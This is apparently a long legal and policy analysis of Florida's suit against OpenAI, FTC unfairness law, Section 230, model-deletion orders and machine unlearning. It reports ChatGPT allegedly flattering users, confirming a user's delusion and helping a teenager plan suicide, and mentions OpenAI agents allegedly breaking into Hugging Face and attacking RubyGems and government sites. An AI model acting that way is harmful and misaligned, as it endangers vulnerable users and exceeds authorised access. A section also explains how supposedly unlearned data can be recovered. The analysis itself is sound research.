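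Loneliness and emotional dependence are less certain grounds for an unfairness claim. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, risks to health and safety can make a practice unfair, but emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. Florida would therefore have a stronger case if it presented dependence as a medical problem, with evidence of diagnoses and lost sleep, or as a financial loss.

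It is also uncertain whether the unfairness test covers harm to people who never used ChatGPT. The complaint describes several killings, including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which two people died. The gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how to operate his gun. A federal appeals court read the unfairness test broadly in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi's website let customers create cheques without properly checking that they controlled the bank account, and fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. The court held Neovi responsible for the strangers' losses even though others committed the fraud. But Neovi had created the false cheques itself, whereas much of what the gunman learned was ordinary information.

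Florida then has to connect the injury to the practice, so showing that ChatGPT gave a terrible answer is not enough. The state argues that OpenAI cut its tests short, that longer tests would have led the company to fix the model, and that the fix would have prevented injuries.

The second step is probably the weakest. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it several times before April 2025, when Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose family's lawsuit features prominently in the complaint, died. Another few weeks of tests in 2024 might not have revealed a problem that appeared only after months of conversations or that a later update introduced. Florida also cannot blame his death on the most famous failure, the excessively flattering update, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after he died. The state needs OpenAI's records of each update, and it needs machine learning experts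 to say which tests other developers were running in 2024 and whether those tests would have caught the problem.

The third step raises the question of the user's earlier condition. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI said the user had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Florida can reply with the rest of the conversation, in which ChatGPT allegedly helped him plan his death and discouraged him from doing something that might have led his family to stop him. Both accounts could be true, so psychiatrists would have to review his medical history and messages to judge how much the conversations added to his existing risk, and they could honestly disagree.

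The state has less to prove about causation than the family does. The federal test covers a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury, so an agency can win by showing that a practice made such deaths more likely, without proving what caused any particular death.

Florida has to show that there would have been fewer deaths or serious injuries if OpenAI had acted differently, and it can't do that with a list of deaths. At the worldwide suicide rate of about nine per 100,000 people a year, around 72,000 people in a group the size of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would have discussed their plans with ChatGPT.

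The studies cited in the complaint don't settle whether ChatGPT harms teenagers. In a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab, participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the extra use. Other cited studies covered chatbots in general or relied on teenagers who had posted online about their overuse, so they can't isolate ChatGPT's effect on a typical teenager.

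OpenAI may hold better evidence. It tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on a sample of users before the wider release in 2025. If it chose those users at random, they and the other users would have started out about equally lonely and ill. The state could then measure the new version's effect by comparing how often each group showed signs of suicidal planning.

Only a very large trial would reveal a small effect. Suppose 0.15% of the old version's users (the overall figure OpenAI has published) show such signs in a week, and the new version raises this to 0.16%. Detecting that increase would take about 2.4 million users per version, according to the earlier formula for comparing two versions. An agency could never run that trial itself, but 2.4 million people is only 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025. Even a clear difference would need interpretation, because people may mention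 suicidal thoughts more often to a chatbot they trust without having more of them.

### Avoidable harm and benefits to others

OpenAI can argue that users could have avoided the harm. It told Levy that ChatGPT is for users 13 and over and that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission. A parent who knew about ChatGPT's parental controls but never turned them on may have been able to prevent the harm.

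But many parents don't know that their child uses ChatGPT, or that their child now confides in a tool meant for homework. Florida can argue that people can't avoid a danger they don't know about. A court is also unlikely to expect a suicidal 14-year-old to protect himself by reading the terms of use.

The question is harder for adults, particularly after two years of news coverage about harmful conversations. Brooks's case is useful here too, because he tried to protect himself. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real or just role-play, and it assured him the discovery was real. Florida can argue that the chatbot defeated the most obvious precaution a user could take. Somebody who ignored warnings from family and friends would be a weaker example.

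Whether conduct is unlawful can depend on what individual consumers knew. In *Porsche Cars North America v. Diamond* (2014), a case that Florida cites, car owners complained that thieves could easily steal their headlights. A Florida appeals court would not let them sue as a group, partly because some owners had known about the thefts and might have avoided them. An attorney general doesn't need permission to represent a group, so the ruling doesn't block the state's suit. But OpenAI could use the same reasoning to argue that some ChatGPT users knew of the risks and might have avoided them.

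Florida does even less to show that the benefits do not outweigh the harm, as its complaint only asserts that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh any benefits. This will be very hard to prove for the product as a whole. OpenAI told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

Those figures are less reassuring than they look. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also use it to discuss suicide. An average of 15 minutes a day could also include a small group of very heavy users. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for five hours a day and the rest for nine minutes, the average would be just under 15 minutes.

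Florida would do better to challenge only the skipped tests, not the sale of ChatGPT as a whole. Skipping them got GPT-4o to users some weeks earlier and let OpenAI beat Google by a day, and a court could reasonably find that these benefits did not outweigh even a small number of deaths. But it is harder to show that a narrower practice caused the injuries. The sale of ChatGPT plainly exposed vulnerable users to it, while the effect of a few more weeks of testing is speculative. Florida has to find a practice specific enough to have few benefits but important enough to have caused serious harm.

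The lack of a safeguard for conversations about self-harm may be the best candidate, but adding one could also harm users. Suppose OpenAI could have added a filter that ends a conversation when the user seems suicidal. If it wrongly interrupted 1% of ChatGPT's other users each week, it would cut off about eight million people, including novelists, nurses and students writing about depression. It might also cut off suicidal users who were getting some comfort from the conversation and had nobody else to talk to. An expert would have to estimate how many people the chatbot had helped and how many it had harmed, and nobody seems to have published good figures for either.

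Florida's complaint asserts that OpenAI could have used "reasonably feasible alternative designs", such as a chatbot without the harmful features, or followed its own scientists' advice on safety tests. It does not describe a particular safeguard or estimate what one would have cost. Florida doesn't have to prove its case in the complaint, but it will need those details before a trial.

### OpenAI's defences and Section 230

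OpenAI has publicly answered the October suits by saying that ChatGPT already has safeguards for teenagers and reminds users to take breaks, and that the company gets advice from outside experts. Its legal arguments are clearer in three private suits over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss those suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information it provides, and that ChatGPT is not a product.

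The first argument is strong when ChatGPT gives the same facts as a library book. It is weaker when the chatbot adapts its advice to a plan the user has described, and weaker still when it encourages the plan. The second argument matters less to consumer agencies than to injured families, because strict product liability applies only to products, while Florida's consumer statute also covers services and any other "thing of value". If a court ruled that ChatGPT is a service, Florida would lose its two product liability claims but keep its four consumer claims.

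OpenAI can also argue that it disclosed the risks publicly. In a 2023 technical report, it warned that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes when users asked for it. Florida uses this warning to show that OpenAI knew about the problem, and the warning is unlikely to have reached the parents who saw OpenAI's advertisements. Free speech is a separate defence, which the widow of one of the shooting victims is already contesting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

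Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, could offer OpenAI the broadest protection. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so a state usually can't hold a social network liable for a user's post that encourages self-harm. The protection applies to state consumer protection claims as well as private suits. But it does not cover information that the company is responsible for creating or developing, even "in part".

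A chatbot company will probably struggle to meet that condition. No other person wrote the message in which ChatGPT told Brooks that his discovery was real. OpenAI could argue that the model learned its words from other people's writing and that users steer it with their questions. But OpenAI chose the training data, fine-tuned the model and wrote the system prompt, so it very likely helped develop the answer. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content. The law's two main drafters in Congress have also said that it wasn't meant to cover generative AI, though neither their statements nor Gorsuch's remark binds a court.

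A company's legal position is stronger when its chatbot mostly repeats someone else's words. If ChatGPT searches the web and quotes a dangerous paragraph from another site, OpenAI is acting more like a search engine. Character.AI is a mixed case because users write the descriptions of many characters, and the company's model writes what those characters say. A court might have to ask whether the harmful part came from the user's description or the model.

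A state can avoid much of the problem by choosing its claim carefully. Section 230 does not protect a company's own false advertisements. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The claim concerned Snap's own design and did not depend on what anybody posted. Florida's claims about missing tests and age checks are similar, though OpenAI will reply that the injuries came from what ChatGPT wrote.

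No court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot wrote. The judge in the Garcia case did not rule on this, because Character Technologies relied on other defences in its request for dismissal. It also seems that no court has decided, after hearing evidence, whether a chatbot caused a user's injury, how much testing a developer owes its users, or how to weigh a chatbot's benefits to most users against its harm to a few.

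### Florida's request for an injunction

A Florida court may soon have to consider some of these questions. On September 28 the state asked it for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, Florida wants to bar minors in the state from ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety, and make the company change features such as first-person language and attempts to prolong conversations. The state also wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that Attorney General James Uthmeier argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology.

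To get the injunction, Florida must show it is likely to win the case. Florida courts often presume irreparable harm when a government enforces a statute, so the strength of the state's claims may matter most. The request about safety claims is the easiest to grant because it would only require OpenAI to stop making statements the court finds are probably false. The ban on minors goes much further. Uthmeier sought a similar order against Snapchat in 2025, but a federal judge refused because the state law behind it was likely unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). The request against OpenAI relies on an older, more general law, and a state judge will decide it.

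Florida's request about new models fits consumer law least well. The state's statute applies to trade or commerce, which it defines as advertising, offering or distributing something, but a model that OpenAI is still building has not reached any consumer. Florida's evidence for this request also has little to do with how ChatGPT treats its users. Stan reports that the motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, attacked the RubyGems coding service and tried to hack US government websites. A court could accept that these serious security failures happened and still ask what injury consumers suffered.

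Florida argues that OpenAI has no reason to object, because its leaders have publicly called for restraint and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". But OpenAI told Levy that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". A company can support a general law without agreeing to stop while its competitors continue. No ruling seems to be public, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks the case, lists the motion as the latest event.

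## Ordering the deletion of models and data

Once an agency has proved a violation or reached a settlement, it has to choose a remedy. One of the harshest that the FTC has used against software companies is algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete unlawfully obtained data and the models or algorithms built with it. The idea comes from fraud cases, in which the agency takes away the profits as well as stopping the fraud. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, extended it to data in 2021, arguing that violators should also give up "the benefits—here, the algorithms—generated from that data" (quoted in Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, 2021).

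Suppose a company trains a face recognition model on a million private photos and deletes the photos when the FTC finds out. The company probably no longer needs them, because the trained model works without them. An order to delete only the photos would let the company keep most of what it wanted from them.

### The orders from 2019 to 2023

The FTC first ordered the deletion of models and data in November 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. The *Final Order* covered the data and any work product derived from it even in part, including "algorithms or equations". It also required the company to name everyone with whom it had shared the data. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt and did not oppose the FTC's motion, so the commissioners decided the case without hearing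 a defence. According to the FTC's opinion, the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, had accepted similar deletion terms in settlements.

Everalbum used photos from customers of its storage app, Ever, to develop face recognition technology. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and the "face embeddings" (numerical descriptions of faces) of users who had not consented to them. Everalbum also had to delete any model or algorithm built "in whole or in part" with Ever users' biometric information. The order sets no minimum, so using a single face to build a model could be enough to require its deletion. The FTC had previously let some companies keep technology built this way, and Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the change an "important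 course correction", according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel.

In 2022 the FTC used the same term in a case that was not about algorithms. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app for children called Kurbo, and the government accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete any models built with the data. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the complaint didn't allege that WW had trained any models, and that nobody had identified one that WW would have to delete. The order may therefore have removed only data.

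Three orders followed in 2023. One required Edmodo, an online classroom platform, to delete models built with children's data that it had collected without the consent of a parent or school. The proposed order, attached to the Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), also imposed a $6 million penalty but suspended it based on Edmodo's sworn financial statements.

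The order against Ring, Amazon's home security camera business, is narrower. It covers models that came from employees' review of customers' videos recorded before March 2018, and only if Ring has identified them or reasonably could. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) also let Ring keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible", provided that its chief executive swore to this and explained why. This exception seems unlikely to apply, since a company can nearly always delete a file. It would matter much more if a company read "deletion" as removing the data's influence from a model that it keeps.

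Amazon got even more lenient deletion terms for Alexa, its voice assistant and the product in this group most like a chatbot. The Department of Justice alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default. Amazon agreed to a $25 million penalty, and the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires it to delete several kinds of data, including the personal information in children's profiles that have been inactive for 18 months. Amazon may not use the deleted data to build or improve any product, but the order expressly allows it to keep using models it built before the deletion.

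| Company | Models or algorithms to delete | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Any that came from the app's Facebook data | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn statement within 30 days |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Any built with Ever users' biometric information | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Any built with children's data from Kurbo | 90 days | Sworn statement |
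| Edmodo, 2023 | Any built with children's data collected without consent | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Ring, 2023 | Identifiable models built from staff review of older videos | 90 days, unless infeasible | Sworn statement; the chief executive must justify any exception |
| Amazon (Alexa), 2023 | None | | |

*FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the order that set the WW deadline. Deadlines for deleting the data itself were often shorter, such as 30 days for the Ring videos.

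In every case the main proof of deletion is the company's own statement, made under penalty of perjury. That should discourage an executive from lying, but an honest executive may not know about a copy on an engineer's computer. The FTC can ask for records and interview employees who agree to talk. It can't learn much from using the product, because a face recognition app that has replaced its model may look the same as one that hasn't.

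### Settlements without deletion in 2026

More recent settlements suggest that the FTC has become less interested in ordering deletion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company whose investors included OkCupid's founders. OkCupid didn't tell its users, and its privacy policy didn't allow the transfer. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match in March 2026. Its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids the two companies to misrepresent how they handle personal data but doesn't require anyone to delete photos or models.

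Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the OkCupid photos, and it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Almost 12 years had passed since Clarifai received the photos, and it did not say how long it had used the models. If it had already replaced them with better ones, it lost very little by deleting them.

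On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Meador told a conference that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but said all options remained open. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) also notes that the FTC required no deletion in a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney. Two settlements don't establish a policy, and a later commission could change course. States can also seek deletion under their own laws. New York's Article 48, for example, will let courts order a company to destroy data, but this power may not extend to a model trained on that data.

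### An untested power

The FTC Act doesn't mention deleting algorithms. Slaughter traced the power to the FTC's authority to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", according to the law firm Mintz. Courts have long allowed the agency to do more than forbid the practice it has condemned, as long as the remedy is reasonably related to that practice.

*Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), one of the main cases on the FTC's choice of remedies, could also help an AI company. A manufacturer sold coats under the name Alpacuna, which wrongly suggested that they contained vicuña, a very expensive wool. The FTC ordered it to drop the name. The Supreme Court agreed that the agency has wide discretion over remedies, but sent the case back because the FTC had not properly considered whether a less drastic step, such as adding an explanation to the label, would be enough. A company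 facing the loss of a model could likewise argue that the FTC should consider whether retraining part of it or filtering its answers would be enough.

If the FTC went straight to court under section 13(b), as it did against Ring, the company could also argue that a deletion order takes away a past gain in another form. Since *AMG Capital*, the agency can use that section only to stop violations, not to recover past gains. The FTC would answer that the company is still using the model, so deletion stops a continuing wrong. That answer is convincing if training on the data was itself unlawful, but weaker if the company obtained the data lawfully and then lied about something else.

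Section 19 is a safer basis when a company has broken an FTC rule, including the children's privacy rule. It lets a court order whatever relief is necessary to redress consumers' injuries, and the remedies it lists are only examples. But it rules out punitive damages, so the agency would have to explain how deleting the model helps the children whose data the company took.

No court seems to have decided in a contested case whether an agency can order a company to delete models and data. Cambridge Analytica offered no defence, and the other companies settled. In the Everalbum, Ring, Edmodo and Alexa settlements, the companies waived the right to challenge the order. A judge who enters an agreed order doesn't decide whether the agency could have won the same terms at trial.

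A large language model would give a company a good test case for challenging a deletion order. Suppose the company trained the model on 10 trillion words, including 10,000 conversations of 1,000 words each that it had no right to use. Those conversations make up one millionth of the data. Under the Everalbum wording, the company would have to delete the whole model. A judge might well ask why it should lose the model over so little data, particularly if nobody can show that the conversations made the model any better.

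### What deletion means for a language model

A company can remove a customer's record from a database by finding it and erasing it. A language model has no such record, because training spreads the effect of each text across billions of parameters that also depend on every other text. The company can delete the whole model, but to keep a working product, it has to find a way to remove the data's influence.

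Full retraining is the most reliable way to remove the influence of unlawful data. The company deletes the data and trains a new model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often call this the "gold standard", since data that the new model never saw can't have affected its parameters. Retraining is also the most expensive option, and the new model won't behave quite like the old one. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) warns that two training runs on the same data can produce models different enough to disrupt the software that relies on them.

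A company can reduce the work of removing data by splitting its data into separate parts in advance, training a small model on each part and combining the models' answers. If some of the data turns out to be unlawful, the company retrains only the small models that were trained on it. With 20 equal parts, retraining one model takes about 5% of the work of retraining them all. Achille and colleagues, who work at Amazon, describe experiments on seven image classification tasks in which methods of this kind cut the work of removing a sample to as little as 0.3% of full retraining. The error rate was higher, since each small model learns from less data.

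Dividing the training data into parts can save little or no retraining if the unlawful data is scattered among them. If a company assigns 100 children's conversations at random to 20 parts, each part has a 0.6% chance of containing none of them (0.95 to the power 100), so the company would almost certainly have to retrain nearly everything. It could instead put all its users' conversations in one part, but a model trained on a single kind of text may be poor. An agency also can't change how an existing model was trained, though it could require the company to separate the data in future.

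Another precaution is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that any small piece of the data has at most a negligible effect on the model. The noise tends to make the model's output worse, and in 2023 Achille and colleagues described the method as untested on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. A typical method is to train the model a little further so that it becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text, while preserving its other answers as far as possible. This takes far less computation than retraining from scratch. It is hard to prove that the information is gone, because a model that no longer repeats a text may still contain it.

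The cheapest option is to filter the model's output, which Bogen and colleagues call suppression and distinguish from removal. A filter may protect a child by stopping the model from repeating the child's address. But the company keeps everything it gained from the data, so a filter alone would not satisfy an order like the one against Everalbum.

Bogen and colleagues also explain why successfully removing data doesn't guarantee what a model will produce. If a company removed every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, the model might still draw him, because it combines what it has learned from other material.

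### Recovering what a model has unlearned

Recent experiments show that unlearning can fail when a model is compressed. Companies often compress models by storing each parameter less precisely (quantisation), which makes them cheaper to run. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites earlier work in which compressing a model to four bits per parameter brought back up to 83% of the material it had supposedly unlearned. *QUAIL* (2026) also reports recovery above 80% in some settings.

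The cause is rounding. *Forgetting That Sticks* gives the example of a model with eight billion parameters, in which unlearning changes each parameter by around 0.000001. The compressed version can store only values about 0.00084 apart, so a change that small pushes a parameter across a rounding boundary only about once in 840 times. Nearly all the parameters therefore round to the same values as before, and the compressed model is close to what it would have been without the unlearning.

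Researchers have made progress on this problem. QUAIL's method makes the changes large enough to survive rounding, and substantially reduced recovery on three datasets. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a similar improvement with another method that keeps the model about as useful.

Changing how an unlearned model selects its next words can also recover information. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this recovered far more personal information than compression did. With one common unlearning method, further unlearning made the model seem to forget more on the usual test, but the researchers could recover more and more information, which was still in the model in a different form. The technique recovered nothing in some other settings, so unlearning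 does not always fail.

How much this matters depends on who has the model. A user who only chats with ChatGPT can't compress it, but anyone can download and compress a model whose parameters the company has published. A company might also undo the unlearning by accident when it compresses its own model to save money. An agency that accepts unlearning as a substitute for deletion should require tests on the version that customers actually use, including deliberate attempts to recover the data. Passing these tests would only show that the known methods of recovering the data had failed.

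### The cost for a small model and a large one

Retraining a model costs some companies little and others a great deal. In 2018 a team led by the teaching group fast.ai trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photos, in 18 minutes, using rented computers that cost about $40. A company that lost a classifier like that could rebuild it the same day if it had enough lawful photos. Collecting and labelling replacement photos might cost much more than the computing.

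Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, a large language model released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours of processor time on more than 16,000 chips, or about 80 days. If renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, the total is about $77 million, nearly two million times the cost of the classifier. This leaves out salaries, failed experiments and fine-tuning, and the best models of 2026 probably cost more.

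| | Image classifier | Llama 3.1, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 18 minutes | About 80 days |
| Computing cost | About $40 | About $77 million at $2.50 per chip-hour |
| Likely effect on lawful users | A feature is missing for a day or so | A lost or older model for months, and retesting of every product built on it |

The FTC usually gave companies 90 days to delete their models. A company that began retraining on the first day would have about ten days left after that for fine-tuning and safety tests. A strict deletion deadline could therefore push a company to rush its testing, as Florida alleges OpenAI did.

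The effect on lawful users is also very different. If a photo app loses its face recognition for a day, its customers have to search through their pictures themselves. An order to delete the models behind ChatGPT could affect more than a billion weekly users, along with businesses that have built products on those models. OpenAI could switch to older models, but only if they weren't trained on the same data.

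Some users would object to losing a model even if its replacement were better. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some of those complaints may be evidence of the emotional dependence that the states now object to. Even so, a court would have to consider how suddenly losing a familiar chatbot would affect attached and possibly vulnerable users.

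An agency can soften the effect of a deletion order by letting the company run the old model until a replacement is ready. But users then keep talking to a model the agency wants deleted, and the company has a reason to delay the replacement.

### Deleting a model because of how it behaves

These orders all involve data that a company should not have collected, kept or used. A chatbot's harmful tendencies usually do not come from such data. If a chatbot agrees with a user's delusions, it may have learned to do so from novels, forum posts and song lyrics, and from graders who preferred agreeable answers. The company may have obtained all of the text and ratings lawfully.

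Even if an agency could order the deletion of lawful data, it would not know which data to choose. Bogen and colleagues point out that removal works on specific items in the training data and cannot target a general pattern, such as knowing how to make a toxic molecule. Agreeing with whatever the user believes is also a general pattern. Removing the thousand worst examples might make little difference, because millions of milder ones would still train the model to behave in a similar way.

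If the company retrains a model on similar data and rewards the same kinds of answers, it should expect the new model to behave similarly. Changing how it grades answers might well help, but it could do that by fine-tuning the model it already has.

A targeted fix is usually much quicker. OpenAI dealt with the flattering version of GPT-4o by going back to an earlier version, which took days and needed no new training. In other cases a company could rewrite the system prompt, add a filter or fine-tune the model on better answers. The typical cost is unclear because companies rarely publish it, but the fixes avoid repeating the main training run. After *Jacob Siegel*, a court would probably ask why an agency had not tried one of them first.

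Targeted fixes can fail too. A filter may miss a cautiously worded message, and fine-tuning may improve the answers in short conversations but not in long ones. If a company has tried several fixes and the chatbot is still dangerous, an agency has good reason to ask that the company stop offering it, at least to children. But the agency can do this without deletion by seeking a ban on using the product, as the FTC did when it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The company can bring the product back if it solves the problem.

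Deletion would also destroy evidence, because families and states suing over a chatbot's answers may need the exact version that produced them. The Everalbum and Edmodo orders let the company keep material it must preserve for a lawsuit. With so many suits pending against OpenAI, a version of ChatGPT that was ordered deleted could stay in storage for years under that exception.

### The threat of deletion

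Supporters could answer that deletion is useful even if agencies rarely order it. According to CyberScoop, experts consider it effective because it imposes significant costs on a company's business model. Those costs matter particularly for the FTC, which generally can't get civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5. A company that sees a 5% chance of having to repeat a $77 million training run faces an expected cost of almost $4 million, more than twice what WW paid, and may decide that asking parents for consent is cheaper.

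The threat of deletion could also help an agency negotiate. A company that fears losing its model may agree to terms the agency might not have won in court, such as independent tests or better age checks.

This is a good argument when a company has misused data, but the threat of deletion has to be believable. A company's lawyers will know that no court has upheld the remedy in a contested case, that a commissioner has called it extreme and that Amazon kept its Alexa models. The threat may be least believable against the largest companies, because the agency would not want to shut down a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. If the complaint is about the chatbot's behaviour and the training data was lawful, the company can reasonably treat the threat as a bluff.

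The threat of deletion can also encourage bad record-keeping. Under the Ring order, a company has to delete only the models it can reasonably identify. If it never records which data went into which model, it may be able to swear truthfully that it found none.

### Children's conversations as training data

Deletion fits best when a company has trained a chatbot on conversations it had no right to use, especially children's. Federal law requires an online service to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13 if the service is aimed at children or knows it is dealing with a child. When the FTC revised its children's privacy rule in 2025, it also took the position that a company needs separate parental consent before giving such data to others to train AI. A company that ignores these requirements could end up with a chatbot that is better at keeping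 children talking because it was trained on children's conversations without the required consent.

The cost may be manageable, because companies often use conversations for fine-tuning rather than for the main training run. Suppose a company fine-tuned its chatbot on ten million conversations, and 200,000 of them came from children whose parents never consented. If it saved a copy of the model from before that step, it can remove the 200,000 conversations and repeat only the fine-tuning. Achille and colleagues similarly recommend training the model first on a "safe core" of data that the company will never have to delete, then adding riskier data.

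Retraining the model without the children's conversations would take away whatever the company gained from them, and its other users would get a slightly different chatbot. It would also protect the children's privacy. Models memorise some of their training text almost word for word, so a model trained on a child's message could repeat it to a stranger.

It would still be hard to find all the conversations. Many children give a false date of birth, and the federal law doesn't cover teenagers. Some companies may not have kept a list of the conversations they trained on. An agency could deal with missing records by reversing the Ring approach and treating every model the company fine-tuned on user conversations in a given period as affected, unless the company can show it left out the children's data.

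## Writing an order on behaviour and checking that it is obeyed

An agency that wants a chatbot to behave differently has to tell the company exactly what to do, because a court may refuse to enforce a vague order. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a laboratory that tested for cancer, because the order was too vague.

A billing manager at LabMD had a file-sharing program on her work computer, against company policy, and it exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC ruled that LabMD's data security was unfair and ordered the company to adopt a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The order would have lasted until at least 2036.

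In *LabMD, Inc. versus Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had broken the law, but still found the FTC's order unenforceable. He imagined the FTC going back to court to complain that LabMD's security program lacked some measure, "x". The FTC's expert says that any reasonable program includes x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The order gives the judge no way to decide who is right, so the FTC can't prove a breach by the "clear and convincing" evidence that a finding of contempt requires. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, he would be rewriting the order, and the FTC might return to ask for y and then z, so that the court would end up managing the company's security.

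An order that "the chatbot must be safe" would have the same problem. Suppose the FTC argues that a safe chatbot gives a crisis line's number every time a user mentions suicide, and the company's psychiatrist testifies that constant referrals make suicidal users stop talking. Nothing in the order would help the judge decide between them.

An order that says "The chatbot must not encourage self-harm" is better, because it forbids specific conduct. But Tjoflat notes that a court can hold a company in contempt only if the company "had the ability to comply". No chatbot company can comply perfectly with an absolute ban.

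The *LabMD* ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can challenge an FTC administrative order in any region where it does business, so a national chatbot company could choose the court that decided *LabMD*. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the FTC's data security settlements used wording similar to the *LabMD* order. The agency has since written more detailed settlements, which name measures such as encryption and yearly staff training. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail. That could be a problem for the state's request that OpenAI develop no new models without independent safety guardrails, unless Florida explains what those guardrails are.

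Legislators can still require "reasonable measures", as California did in Adam's Law, because the court objected to the order, not to the standard behind it. A state could prove that a company's measures were unreasonable, but its order would have to name the missing measures.

### Rite Aid: stop, then test

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its pharmacies between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that Rite Aid had not tested its accuracy before using it. Over five days, one stored image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Employees in one store stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

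The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. A ban like this is easy to check, because an inspector only has to find out whether the system is running. For any similar system that Rite Aid used later, the order required a written risk assessment, tests before launch and new tests at least once a year. The tests had to resemble actual use and show whether errors were more common for particular groups, such as women or Black customers. If Rite Aid lacked good scientific evidence that the matches were likely to be accurate, it had to stop using the system.

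Companies normally benefit from delay, but a company barred from offering its chatbot to minors until it passed a test would lose business by delaying. However, the Rite Aid order set no maximum rate of false matches, so experts could still have argued over what "likely to be accurate" meant. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, before its ban on facial recognition ended, so we won't learn how well the order's testing requirements would have worked.

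### The Meta judgment

The consent judgment that a federal judge in California entered against Meta on August 26, 2026 contains many more numbers. It settles claims by most states that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to make teenagers use them compulsively, which Meta denies. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) sets out the main terms.

| Duty | Measure | Due |
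|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use; longer or more prominent pauses at 60 and 90 minutes a day | December 2026 |
| Daily limit for teenagers | Two hours across both apps, unless a parent raises it | February 2027 |
| Night block for teenagers | Midnight to 6 am, unless a parent lifts it | February 2027 |
| Age checks licensed from other companies | At most 10% of users aged 16–17, and 3% of those aged 13–15, wrongly classed as adults | August 2027 |
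| Age checks that Meta builds itself | At most 14% and 7% at first, then 10% and 5% | August 2027, then August 2028 |

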